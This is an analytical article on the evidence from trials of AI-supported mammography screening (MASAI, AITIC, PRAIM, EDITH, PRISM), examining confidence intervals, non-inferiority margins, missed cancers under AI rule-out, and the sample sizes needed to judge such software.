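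The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists turned on these marks only after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall any woman in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they couldn't pick the easier list.

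| | Reading with AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. It had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so false alarms hardly increased. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which went to ordinary double reading. Mia failed to analyse far more in Aberdeen.

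### Why a 12% fall remains unproven

The main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The ratio of those rates, 0.88, is the basis for the 12% reduction announced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news item supplied by *The Lancet*.

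The trial was designed only to test whether reading with AI was non-inferior, defined in advance as raising the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it therefore had to stay below 1.20. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its criterion. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

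The confidence interval is wide almost entirely because there were few interval cancers, 82 in one group and 93 in the other. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.151. The logarithm of 0.88 is about −0.13, and adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.151 gives a range from −0.43 to 0.17, which converts back to a ratio between 0.65 and 1.18.

The trial passed narrowly. By the same formula, if the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper end would have been 1.21, just over the limit. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper end would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even though the two methods had performed identically. The trial succeeded partly because the AI group happened to do better, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 41% of such trials even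 if AI had no effect.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women. The confidence interval runs from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, or from seven fewer to about three more per 10,000 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the 12% fall nonsignificant, but some specialists have treated it as established. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, called it a "clinically relevant improvement" in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI* (2026).

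The 20% margin is also looser than it looks, allowing up to 35 additional interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. In many interval cancers, the tumour was invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram. ecancer cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20–30% of all interval cancers. At 30%, readers would have to miss two-thirds more visible cancers before the total number of interval cancers rose by 20%.

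Deciding which interval cancers were visible at screening is a matter of judgement. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 women who later had an interval cancer. They classed 17% of the cancers as missed, 41% as showing nothing, and the rest as having minimal signs. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now doing a similar review of its own cases. Fewer visible misses in the AI group would be better evidence of a benefit than the total number of interval cancers is.

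### The 65 additional cancers

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that AI prevented many interval cancers. Sensitivity in MASAI is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. It was 338/420 in the AI group and 262/355 in the double-reading group. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338/431).

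Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses in total. Chance may explain part of the difference. Double reading would probably have found some of the additional cancers at the next screen, up to two years later. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

The types of cancer suggest that most of the extra detections were earlier diagnoses. Hernström and colleagues count 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The group also had 23 more early, in situ cancers, but no more of the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. The next screening round, which Lång also plans to study, will provide a better test, because earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

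MASAI's results also may not apply in other settings. The trial took place in one region of one country, with mammography machines from one manufacturer (GE) and one AI system, and it has no data on race or ethnicity. All but two of the 16 radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and most read over 5,000 a year. An inexperienced radiologist reading alone might miss more of the cancers that the software scored low. Another make of machine may also need different thresholds for the AI's scores.

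The software has since changed as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be the same product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that readers had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%). An update can therefore improve agreement with radiologists without improving detection of the cancers they miss.

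Even so, MASAI is a large randomised trial in ordinary screening, and it is good evidence that one experienced radiologist with this software can replace two for most women. Jessie Gommers, its first author, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### No reader for the lowest scores

AITIC went further by removing human reading from some examinations. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, examinations that the software scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

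The team had experience with both parts of the plan. It had simulated the automatic clearing on 15,987 stored pairs of examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists*. The Córdoba unit had also used AI to support its readers for a year before the trial (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*).

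OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a human reading | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

In the Córdoba trial, the AI strategy reduced the workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). It also recalled 14.8% more women, or about 220. That is about seven additional recalls for each additional cancer, whereas in MASAI the two numbers were nearly equal.

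The abstract describes the recall rate as "not noninferior", while Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that it achieved non-inferiority. The results support the abstract. The team had allowed a relative increase of up to 5%, and the confidence interval for the actual increase ran from 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above that limit.

### What the paired design reveals

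In a paired trial, researchers apply both strategies to the same people. Women in Córdoba had further tests if either strategy called for them, so the team could tell which strategy had found each cancer.

| | Found by the AI strategy | Missed by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Found by standard reading | 174 | 24 |
| Missed by standard reading | 54 | Unknown |

MASAI can't yet show this. When an interval cancer appeared in the trial's AI group, nobody could tell whether a second reader would have found it. Lång's team plans to run the software on the double-reading group's mammograms, which would show how many of the cancers those readers found would have received low scores.

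Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed in Córdoba, 11 were in examinations with scores of 1 to 7, which no radiologist would have read. The other 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI and passed as normal. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with its software against 54 missed without it. The fair comparison counts all 24 against the 54, which still favours the AI strategy but by much less.

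The AI strategy both cleared low-scoring examinations automatically and helped radiologists read the rest. All of the gain in cancers found came from that help, since automatic clearing can't find cancers and in this case missed 11. A programme could use the help without the clearing. If two radiologists had also read the low-scoring examinations, the total would have been 239 cancers instead of 228. The increase in cancers found is therefore a poor argument for leaving mammograms unread, although the saving in readings may still be a good one.

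The 11 cancers among the 19,917 examinations cleared without a reading amount to about 5.5 in 10,000. That is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancers that the standard readers also missed. Lubarsky's figure for his New York hospitals was 3 in 10,000.

According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything for 10 of the 11 cancers, which suggests that most were hard to see. A single radiologist reading the low-scoring examinations would therefore probably have found about six of the cancers, the one that both readers noticed and half of the other ten.

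### What interval cancers must still show

Because of its paired design, the Córdoba trial can't compare the two strategies' interval cancer rates, the outcome MASAI was built to measure. If the software cleared a woman's scan but the standard readers found cancer, she was treated, so the cancer never became an interval cancer. Any interval cancers that do appear will be ones both strategies missed, so they can't show which strategy is safer.

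If a programme had relied on the AI strategy, the 11 women would have gone home with their cancers undetected. Had all 11 cancers been diagnosed before the next screen, they would have added 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women, equal to the largest increase that MASAI's margin allowed. The extra cancers found by the AI strategy would have offset some of this increase, but probably not one for one. In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, and that reduction may be due to chance.

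The AI strategy in Córdoba found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more in situ ones. If many of the additional cancers would have grown slowly, finding them doesn't make up for missing a fast-growing one. A study could settle this by randomly assigning women to standard reading or to a programme that actually leaves low-scoring exams unread, then counting interval cancers in both groups. Such a study needs far more women than a paired trial, as the EDITH trial's size suggests.

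Follow-up in Córdoba would still be useful. Checking which of the 19,917 cleared women later had cancer would show how often a low score was wrong, including in cases the radiologists also missed.

A programme would also need to replace the reader's check on positioning. The Córdoba team, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, calls automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI "necessary steps" before anyone adopts such a system. The trial excluded women with breast implants or symptoms, so these women would still need human readers.

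### Ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis

An ordinary mammogram is a two-dimensional (2D) picture, in which normal tissue above or below a tumour can hide it. In tomosynthesis, the machine takes several low-dose images from different angles and combines them into a stack of thin slices. Radiologists can see more, but have many more images to read.

In AITIC, 17,333 women had 2D mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. They were randomly assigned to one or the other, according to the trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The comparison between the two should therefore be fair, though it applies to one centre with one manufacturer's machines.

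| Change with the AI strategy | 2D mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Cancers found | 1.6 more per 1,000 women | Little change |
| Women recalled | 1.3 percentage points more | Little change |
| Known cancers among the unread examinations | 2 | 9 |

About 28 of the 30 additional cancers came from 2D mammography. In tomosynthesis, the software greatly reduced reading but didn't noticeably improve detection. Radiology Business calls the results consistent across the two modalities, but only the workload results were.

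About 1 in 1,000 of the tomosynthesis examinations cleared by the software had a known cancer, compared with about 1 in 5,400 of the cleared 2D examinations. With only 11 cancers in total, the difference is only suggestive. It may also be due to how cancers were counted, rather than to the software reading tomosynthesis worse. A cancer the software missed was counted only if the standard readers found it, and they can see more on tomosynthesis. Some of the women cleared on 2D mammograms may have had equally subtle cancers that nobody has found yet.

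### PRAIM and the readers' choice

PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, covered far more variety than either trial, with 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five suppliers (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). But radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI or their usual one, so examinations were not assigned at random.

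The radiologists' choice of viewer nearly spoiled the comparison. Their worklist showed which mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer, then switched to the usual viewer for the rest. Suppose a radiologist has 1,000 mammograms, the software tags 600 as normal, and all 6 cancers are among the other 400. The AI group would then have no cancers and the comparison group would have 15 per 1,000, even if the software didn't affect anyone's decisions.

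Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to have been read with or without AI, given the software's tag and the pair of readers.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
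| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment doubled the difference in cancers found and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may well be right, since several other methods produced similar results. But unlike MASAI's result, the published result depends on such an adjustment.

Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, but the researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the ones the software tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with screening without AI, the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower and cancer detection 16.7% higher. The increase in detection came from a separate function, an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. Those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

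The calculation assumes that the tagged mammograms contained only the cancers that radiologists found in them. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists may look less carefully at a mammogram that the software has tagged as normal. Their median reading time for tagged mammograms in the AI group was 16 seconds, about half that for mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. But the groups weren't randomised, and radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of the women with tagged mammograms in the AI group, which doesn't fit with less careful reading. Whatever the reason, 20 is probably too low an estimate of the cancers that rule-out would miss.

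In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram. At that pace, keeping one radiologist to read the 19,917 examinations cleared in Córdoba would take roughly 216 hours and find perhaps six cancers, or one for every 36 hours of reading. Some programmes would gladly commit that time, but others don't have enough radiologists.

Follow-up for interval cancers in PRAIM is still under way. Vara updated the AI models three times during the study. Such updates are normal in hospital use, but they make it harder to attribute the results, including those from follow-up, to a particular version.

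### Whether the results apply in the United States

Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* that European results may not carry over to American practice. American women usually have screening every year instead of every two or three, mostly with tomosynthesis and a single reader. The population is also more diverse. Most of the team works for DeepHealth, which sells software designed for American screening, so the team has a reason to stress these differences, but they are real. Radiologists in the study recalled 10.6% of women before they had the AI, compared with 1.9% in MASAI's double-reading group.

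The savings depend on how many radiologists would otherwise read each exam. MASAI's method would increase an American radiology department's work by about 15%, because every woman there now gets one reading and those at highest risk would get two. AITIC's 22,768 readings are 63.6% fewer than double reading requires, but only 27% fewer than single reading requires. An American hospital could save the full 63.6% by having one radiologist read the higher-scoring exams, but AITIC's results come from having two radiologists read them.

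This matters for Katz's rule-out plan in New York, which most closely matches AITIC's tomosynthesis group. The AI strategy didn't noticeably raise detection in that group. American women would be safer in one respect, because someone whose cancer the software missed would have another mammogram in a year rather than two. The software would also be held to a lower standard, because it would be compared with a single reader, who would have missed some of the 11 cancers anyway.

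The American study tested adding human reading. Radiologists at 109 sites in four states read with AI, and a breast specialist reviewed any examination that they cleared but the software scored as suspicious, which was 8% of examinations. The cancer detection rate rose from 4.6 per 1,000 across 370,692 examinations in the months before to 5.6 per 1,000 across 208,891 examinations with the new process. The recall rate rose to 11.1%, with about six more recalls for each additional cancer detected.

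Louis and colleagues found similar improvements at all five practices and among Black, Hispanic and white women, which is encouraging because MASAI has no such data. But the study compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes between the two could have contributed to the improvements. It also had too little follow-up to count interval cancers.

### Which readings the studies removed

The four studies here were designed to answer different questions, so their results should not be combined into one figure for AI in breast screening. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines results from MASAI and two other prospective trials, but advises readers not to use the combined figure for the same reason.

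| Study | Usual readers | Human reading removed | Who read the low-risk mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two | The second reading for scores 1–9 | One radiologist |
| AITIC | Two | Both readings for scores 1–7, in one of two parallel strategies | Two radiologists, under the standard strategy |
| PRAIM | Two | None, except in a later calculation | Two radiologists |
| Louis and colleagues | One | None; a second look added for 8% | One radiologist |

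ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the review, compared AI's own readings with those of two radiologists in Sweden. AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as the two radiologists. AI alone found 0.98 times as many, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. This is the most direct evidence here on AI as the only reader, but it is another paired comparison, so the women also had human readings.

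In all five studies, at least one radiologist looked at every woman's mammogram, so the studies could not measure how many interval cancers appear when no radiologist does.

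## The EDITH trial and the size of a sufficient study

In the largest trial of AI in breast screening, too, people will read every mammogram, but the trial shows roughly how large a study can be in practice. NDTV reports that EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge on 23 November 2026. The trial is expected to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 UK sites over three years and cost £10 million, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

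The trial's public registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (ISRCTN, 2025), gives the exact target as 660,000 women and describes three ways of reading their mammograms.

| Group | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Standard | Two people |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI |
| AI first | The AI, then one person if it rates cancer unlikely or two if it rates cancer likely |

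In all three groups, a third person or a panel settles disagreements about whether to recall a woman. In the AI-first group, the readers know the AI's result, and the highest-scoring mammograms always go to the third person or panel.

The trial randomly assigns whole clinic days, so all the women a site screens on one day are in the same group. Each site uses one of four AI systems, also chosen at random. The registry entry doesn't name the systems or the makes of mammography machine. If the AI can't read a mammogram, for example because the woman has implants, two people read it. She still counts in her original group, so the results will include mammograms the AI couldn't read.

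When a site joins, two people initially read every mammogram as usual while the AI also runs. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that this lets staff check that the AI works as expected. A problem like Grampian's would probably show up during this phase, but a fall in the number of cancers found would not.

### EDITH's outcomes and margins

EDITH has two main outcomes, the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The team considers finding one more cancer per 1,000 women worthwhile, and will accept at most two more recalls per 1,000.

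The recall limit is strict. With 220,000 women in each group and a recall rate of about 45 per 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 1.2 per 1,000 either way. To rule out an increase of more than 2 per 1,000, the observed increase would have to be below about 0.8. In MASAI it was 1.5, so an AI that performed as well as MASAI's could fail EDITH's recall test.

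The entry oddly gives the null hypothesis for the cancer-detection test as a difference smaller than 1 per 1,000. Read literally, this means the whole confidence interval would have to lie above 1 per 1,000 to reject it. EDITH would measure the difference to within about 0.5 per 1,000, so even a gain of 1.4, as in MASAI, would not be enough. The team may instead intend the usual approach of testing for any difference and using 1 per 1,000 only to choose the trial's size.

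Interval cancers are a secondary outcome. The team will do its main analysis before counting them, and its final analysis after every woman has had a second screen or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment takes three years, the final analysis can't happen before late 2032.

Near the end of the trial, the team will also test the AI systems on stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. The live trial can't show this reliably because each system will run at only seven or eight sites. A system that happens to get sites with difficult cases or unfamiliar machines will look worse than it is.

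### PRISM in the United States

American researchers are running PRISM, a trial that will include 400,000 screening examinations at six health systems, according to UCLA's *A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance*. It compares a single radiologist reading tomosynthesis unaided with one helped by Transpara, the software used in MASAI. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* confirms that a radiologist reads every examination, so PRISM tests whether AI improves readings but doesn't reduce the number of them.

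Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, describes PRISM's design. A computer assigns each examination at random as soon as the technologist takes the images, and radiologists can't sort their worklists by AI result. This should prevent the problem that nearly spoiled PRAIM, where radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the software. The main outcomes are again cancers found and women recalled. PRISM counts interval cancers for one year after each screen, so it can finish in March 2030, well before EDITH.

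*Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, a 2025 editorial by Lee and Hannah Milch, lists the aims of using AI in mammography as finding more cancers, recalling fewer women and improving workflow. The editorial accompanied an external test of a commercial system. Such a test can show how well software detects cancer, but it takes a trial in a working clinic to show whether radiologists who use the software will recall fewer women. Lee and Milch both help lead PRISM, whose two main outcomes correspond to the first two aims.

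Lee and Milch's aims all concern AI that works with a radiologist. Removing the radiologist requires evidence about what the software misses when no radiologist reads the images. Whether a study is large enough to provide that evidence depends mostly on how many of its participants have the disease.

### Counting cancers

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a study needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people with the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 384 cancers. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a rate within the range Eisemann and colleagues found in Germany, the study would have to screen 64,000 women.

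Those 64,000 women are enough for one figure on one type of machine. Each type needs its own figure, as Blum and colleagues' results on the Philips machine showed, so five types would take 320,000 women. EDITH is large enough for that if the women are spread evenly across the machines. If only 5% of them have their mammograms on one make, the figure for that make will be based on about 200 cancers and have a margin of error of just over four points. The same holds for an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the women.

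Software versions increase the number further. The UK audit found seven models of machine, each running at least two software versions, which makes at least 14 combinations. Testing each combination on 64,000 women would take about 900,000 women in total. The NHS screens about 2.1 million women a year, so this is possible in principle, but some versions would be out of use before the study ended. Testing several AI systems adds less to the total, because they can all read the same stored images.

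A sensitivity of 90% is also optimistic for screening when the count includes interval cancers. Double reading in MASAI reached 73.8%. At a sensitivity of 75%, the same three-point margin requires 800 cancers instead of 384.

### Interval cancers

A rule-out trial would need to compare interval cancers between women whose low-scoring mammograms nobody read and women who had the usual reading. MASAI had 175 interval cancers across its two groups. If five manufacturers had supplied the machines equally, there would have been 35 for each, or about 17 or 18 per group. Even if the two groups had identical results, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them would run from about 0.5 to 1.9. A trial of 105,934 women therefore couldn't rule out, for any one manufacturer, that AI had raised interval cancers by half.

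EDITH will measure changes in interval cancers more precisely because it is larger and British women wait three years between screens, which leaves more time for these cancers to appear. Grampian's figures suggest roughly 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 660 in each of EDITH's groups. The table shows the largest increase in interval cancers that would remain plausible if two groups had the same number.

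| Result for | Interval cancers per group | Largest plausible increase |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trial | 660 | 11% |
| One of four AI systems | 165 | 24% |
| One of five makes of machine | 132 | 27% |
| One AI system on one make | 33 | 62% |

Even with EDITH's data, it would therefore be difficult to show that a particular AI system meets MASAI's 20% limit, let alone that it does so on a particular machine.

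The same method gives the size needed for a two-group trial in which low-scoring mammograms actually go unread. These figures assume 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, no true difference between the groups, and an 80% chance of a successful result.

| Largest acceptable increase in interval cancers | Interval cancers needed per group | Women needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 472 | 315,000 |
| 10% | 1,730 | 1.15 million |
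| 5% | 6,590 | 4.4 million |

A 20% limit may be too loose for this purpose. The 11 cancers in Córdoba's unread mammograms would have added at most 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 12% of the British rate. A programme that added that many could still pass a trial with a 20% limit. A trial would need more than 800,000 women to rule out an increase of that size.

### Findings too rare to test

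Some diseases are so rare that even a large study includes only a few cases. If software misses none of *n* cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is close to 3/*n*.

To exclude a miss rate of 1% or more, software would therefore have to detect 300 cases out of 300. If it missed one, the study would need about 474 cases. For a finding that appears once in 10,000 examinations, collecting 300 cases would take about 3 million examinations, or about 17 months of the entire NHS breast-screening programme. EDITH's 660,000 women would include about 66 such cases. If the software detected all of them, the trial could exclude only miss rates above about 4.5%.

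This is a bigger obstacle for chest X-rays, with their dozens of possible findings, than for mammograms.

### When patients come in groups

The calculations so far treat patients as independent. But patients at the same centre share machines and staff, so their results tend to be alike, and a study of them contains less information than a study of the same number of independent patients. If each centre has *m* patients and the correlation between the results of two patients at the same centre is ρ, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients as it would if they were independent. This factor is called the design effect.

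Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose ρ is 0.001. If a clinic day has 50 women, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.001, or 1.05, so randomising clinic days barely reduces EDITH's effective sample size. If EDITH had randomised whole sites instead, with 22,000 women each, the design effect would be about 23, and its 660,000 women would have provided only as much information as fewer than 29,000 independent women. Because every site uses all three ways of reading, differences between sites also largely cancel out of the comparison.

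Patients scanned by the same technologist also form a group, especially in ultrasound. Suppose a study has 384 patients with a disease, and the correlation between patients who share a technologist is 0.05.

| Sonographers | Patients each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 38 | 2.87 | 134 |
| 96 | 4 | 1.15 | 334 |

Recruiting more sonographers would improve this study far more than having the same ten scan more patients. If each of the ten scanned ten times as many patients, the study would include 3,840 patients but provide only as much information as about 190 independent patients.

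### Predicting accuracy at the next hospital

A hospital thinking of buying software wants to know how accurate it will be there. If accuracy differs between centres, the hospital can't learn this from a study's average, however precise.

Suppose ten centres test some software and find an average sensitivity of 90%. Statisticians usually analyse such figures on the logit scale, which converts a proportion *p* into the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because this keeps intervals from going above 100%. On that scale, 90% becomes 2.20. Suppose also that the standard deviation between centres is 0.5 and the standard error of the average is 0.17. About two-thirds of the centres would then have a sensitivity between 85% and 94%.

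The confidence interval for the average is 2.20 ± 2.26 × 0.17, which is 86% to 93% when converted back to percentages. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten centres. The interval for a new centre must also include the spread between centres. The combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.17²), or 0.53, so the interval is 2.20 ± 2.26 × 0.53, which is 73% to 97%.

A study could therefore truthfully report a sensitivity of "90% (86–93%)" while the next hospital to install the software got 75%, which would raise the number of missed cancers from 100 to 250 in every 1,000.

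The table shows that adding centres narrows the first interval much more than the second, assuming the same number of cancers at each centre.

| Centres in the study | Spread between centres | Interval for the average | Interval for a new centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 86–93% | 73–97% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 88–92% | 76–96% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 90% exactly | 77–96% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 88–92% | 85–94% |

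Once a study has a few dozen centres, adding more hardly helps a new hospital. Anything that makes centres more alike, such as setting the threshold locally, would help it much more, so one enormous trial can't replace the repeated local testing needed in the Grampian case. A large trial is still useful for measuring how much results differ between centres. EDITH could estimate this across 30 sites because its planned analysis accounts for clinic days within sites.

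*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* shows how wide the second interval can be. It found an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, but the 95% interval for a new setting ran from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the year of publication nor the type of study explained the variation. Part of the spread comes from differences between the products tested, so a hospital could avoid some of it by choosing a better product. The review still advises programmes to test software locally before relying on the average.

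These intervals are also valid only if the new hospital resembles the ones in the study. If all ten centres are large teaching hospitals with recent machines, the calculation is of little use to a small clinic with an old machine.

### Making the study smaller

Researchers can collect 300 images of a rare tumour from archives at many hospitals, which gives them as many cases as screening 3 million people would, at a small fraction of the cost.

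Constance Lehman, a Harvard radiologist, warns in RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening* that results from collections with many added cancers are unlikely to carry over directly to ordinary practice, partly because radiologists in such studies see far more cancers than usual. That matters less for software working alone, because a fixed program gives an image the same score regardless of the other images in the set. But archives mostly contain tumours that somebody found, often large or typical ones, so software may do worse on the cases in a clinic. Such a collection also can't show how many healthy people the software would flag as abnormal. It makes sense to test software on archives for rare findings and on ordinary patients for everything else.

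Pooling trials would help measure interval cancers. PRISM will place anonymised data in a public repository, and EDITH's team will consider requests for its data. MASAI and PRISM both use Transpara, so together they could give a firmer estimate of its effect than either alone, although MASAI removed a second reader while PRISM keeps its single reader. A person reads every mammogram in all three trials, so pooling their data cannot directly measure what happens when AI reads mammograms alone.

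EDITH's stored mammograms could come close. Researchers could run the AI on mammograms from the standard group, where two people read every image without AI, and count the cancers among women with low scores, including later interval cancers. If the AI rated the same share low as in Córdoba, about 140,000 of the group's 220,000 women would have a low score, compared with 19,917 in Córdoba. EDITH could give a much firmer estimate of how many cancers rule-out would leave unread, without putting any woman at risk.

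Programmes can also remove readers in stages. After replacing the second reader, a programme might leave only the lowest-scoring tenth of mammograms unread, and raise that share if few cancers turned up among them. This limits the harm if the software is worse than expected, but the safest stages provide the least information. If the lowest tenth contains one cancer in 10,000 mammograms, a programme that screens 660,000 women will find about seven there, too few to detect a difference between machines or hospitals.

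*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which Moshina and colleagues ran software on 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the examinations rated high-risk to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 2.7% is only five women, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

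### Checking the software after the reader has gone

A hospital that adopts rule-out can have radiologists re-read a random sample of the films the software cleared. The sample size needed depends on the usual miss rate and on how large an increase the hospital wants to detect.

Suppose a hospital accepts that 0.5% of cleared chest X-rays show a missed disease, and wants to detect a rise to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need radiologists to re-read about 1,600 cleared X-rays. They would expect to find 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the hospital investigated whenever they found 13 or more, it would have about a 6% chance of investigating when the rate had not changed and about an 81% chance of detecting a doubling.

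That is manageable but slow. If the software clears 200 films a week and radiologists re-read one in five, they will need 40 weeks to reach 1,600. If the miss rate doubled at the start of that period, the software would clear about 80 abnormal films before the audit was complete, instead of 40. Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, but the pooled figures might hide a problem at one of them.

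The calculation also assumes that the second look finds every miss. If radiologists find only half the misses, they will measure rates of 0.25% and 0.5%, and the audit will need about 3,200 films.

Breast screening is harder still. In Córdoba, about 5.5 in 10,000 cleared examinations had a known cancer. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 14,600 re-readings, assuming the readers found every cancer. A programme could mostly re-read mammograms that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. It would still need to re-read some with very low scores, because software that fails badly might give a large tumour a very low score.

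Audits that re-read scans can therefore detect a large fall in accuracy within months in general radiology, but in breast screening they can only supplement records of who is later diagnosed with cancer. EDITH's stated aims include developing a method for monitoring AI nationwide after the trial, and that method may prove as useful as the trial's main results.

### Whether these demands are excessive

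Patients go without the benefits of AI while researchers gather evidence on this scale. The UK government announced EDITH in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start in April with five AI systems. Recruitment began 19 months after that, with four. In that time the NHS screened about 3.3 million women. If AI finds one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, using it everywhere from April 2025 would have found about 3,300 cancers sooner. Some of these would never have caused harm, and readers would have found some at the next screen, but others were probably dangerous.

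The cardiologist Eric Topol argues in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I* that the evidence already justifies using AI as an aid for every mammogram.

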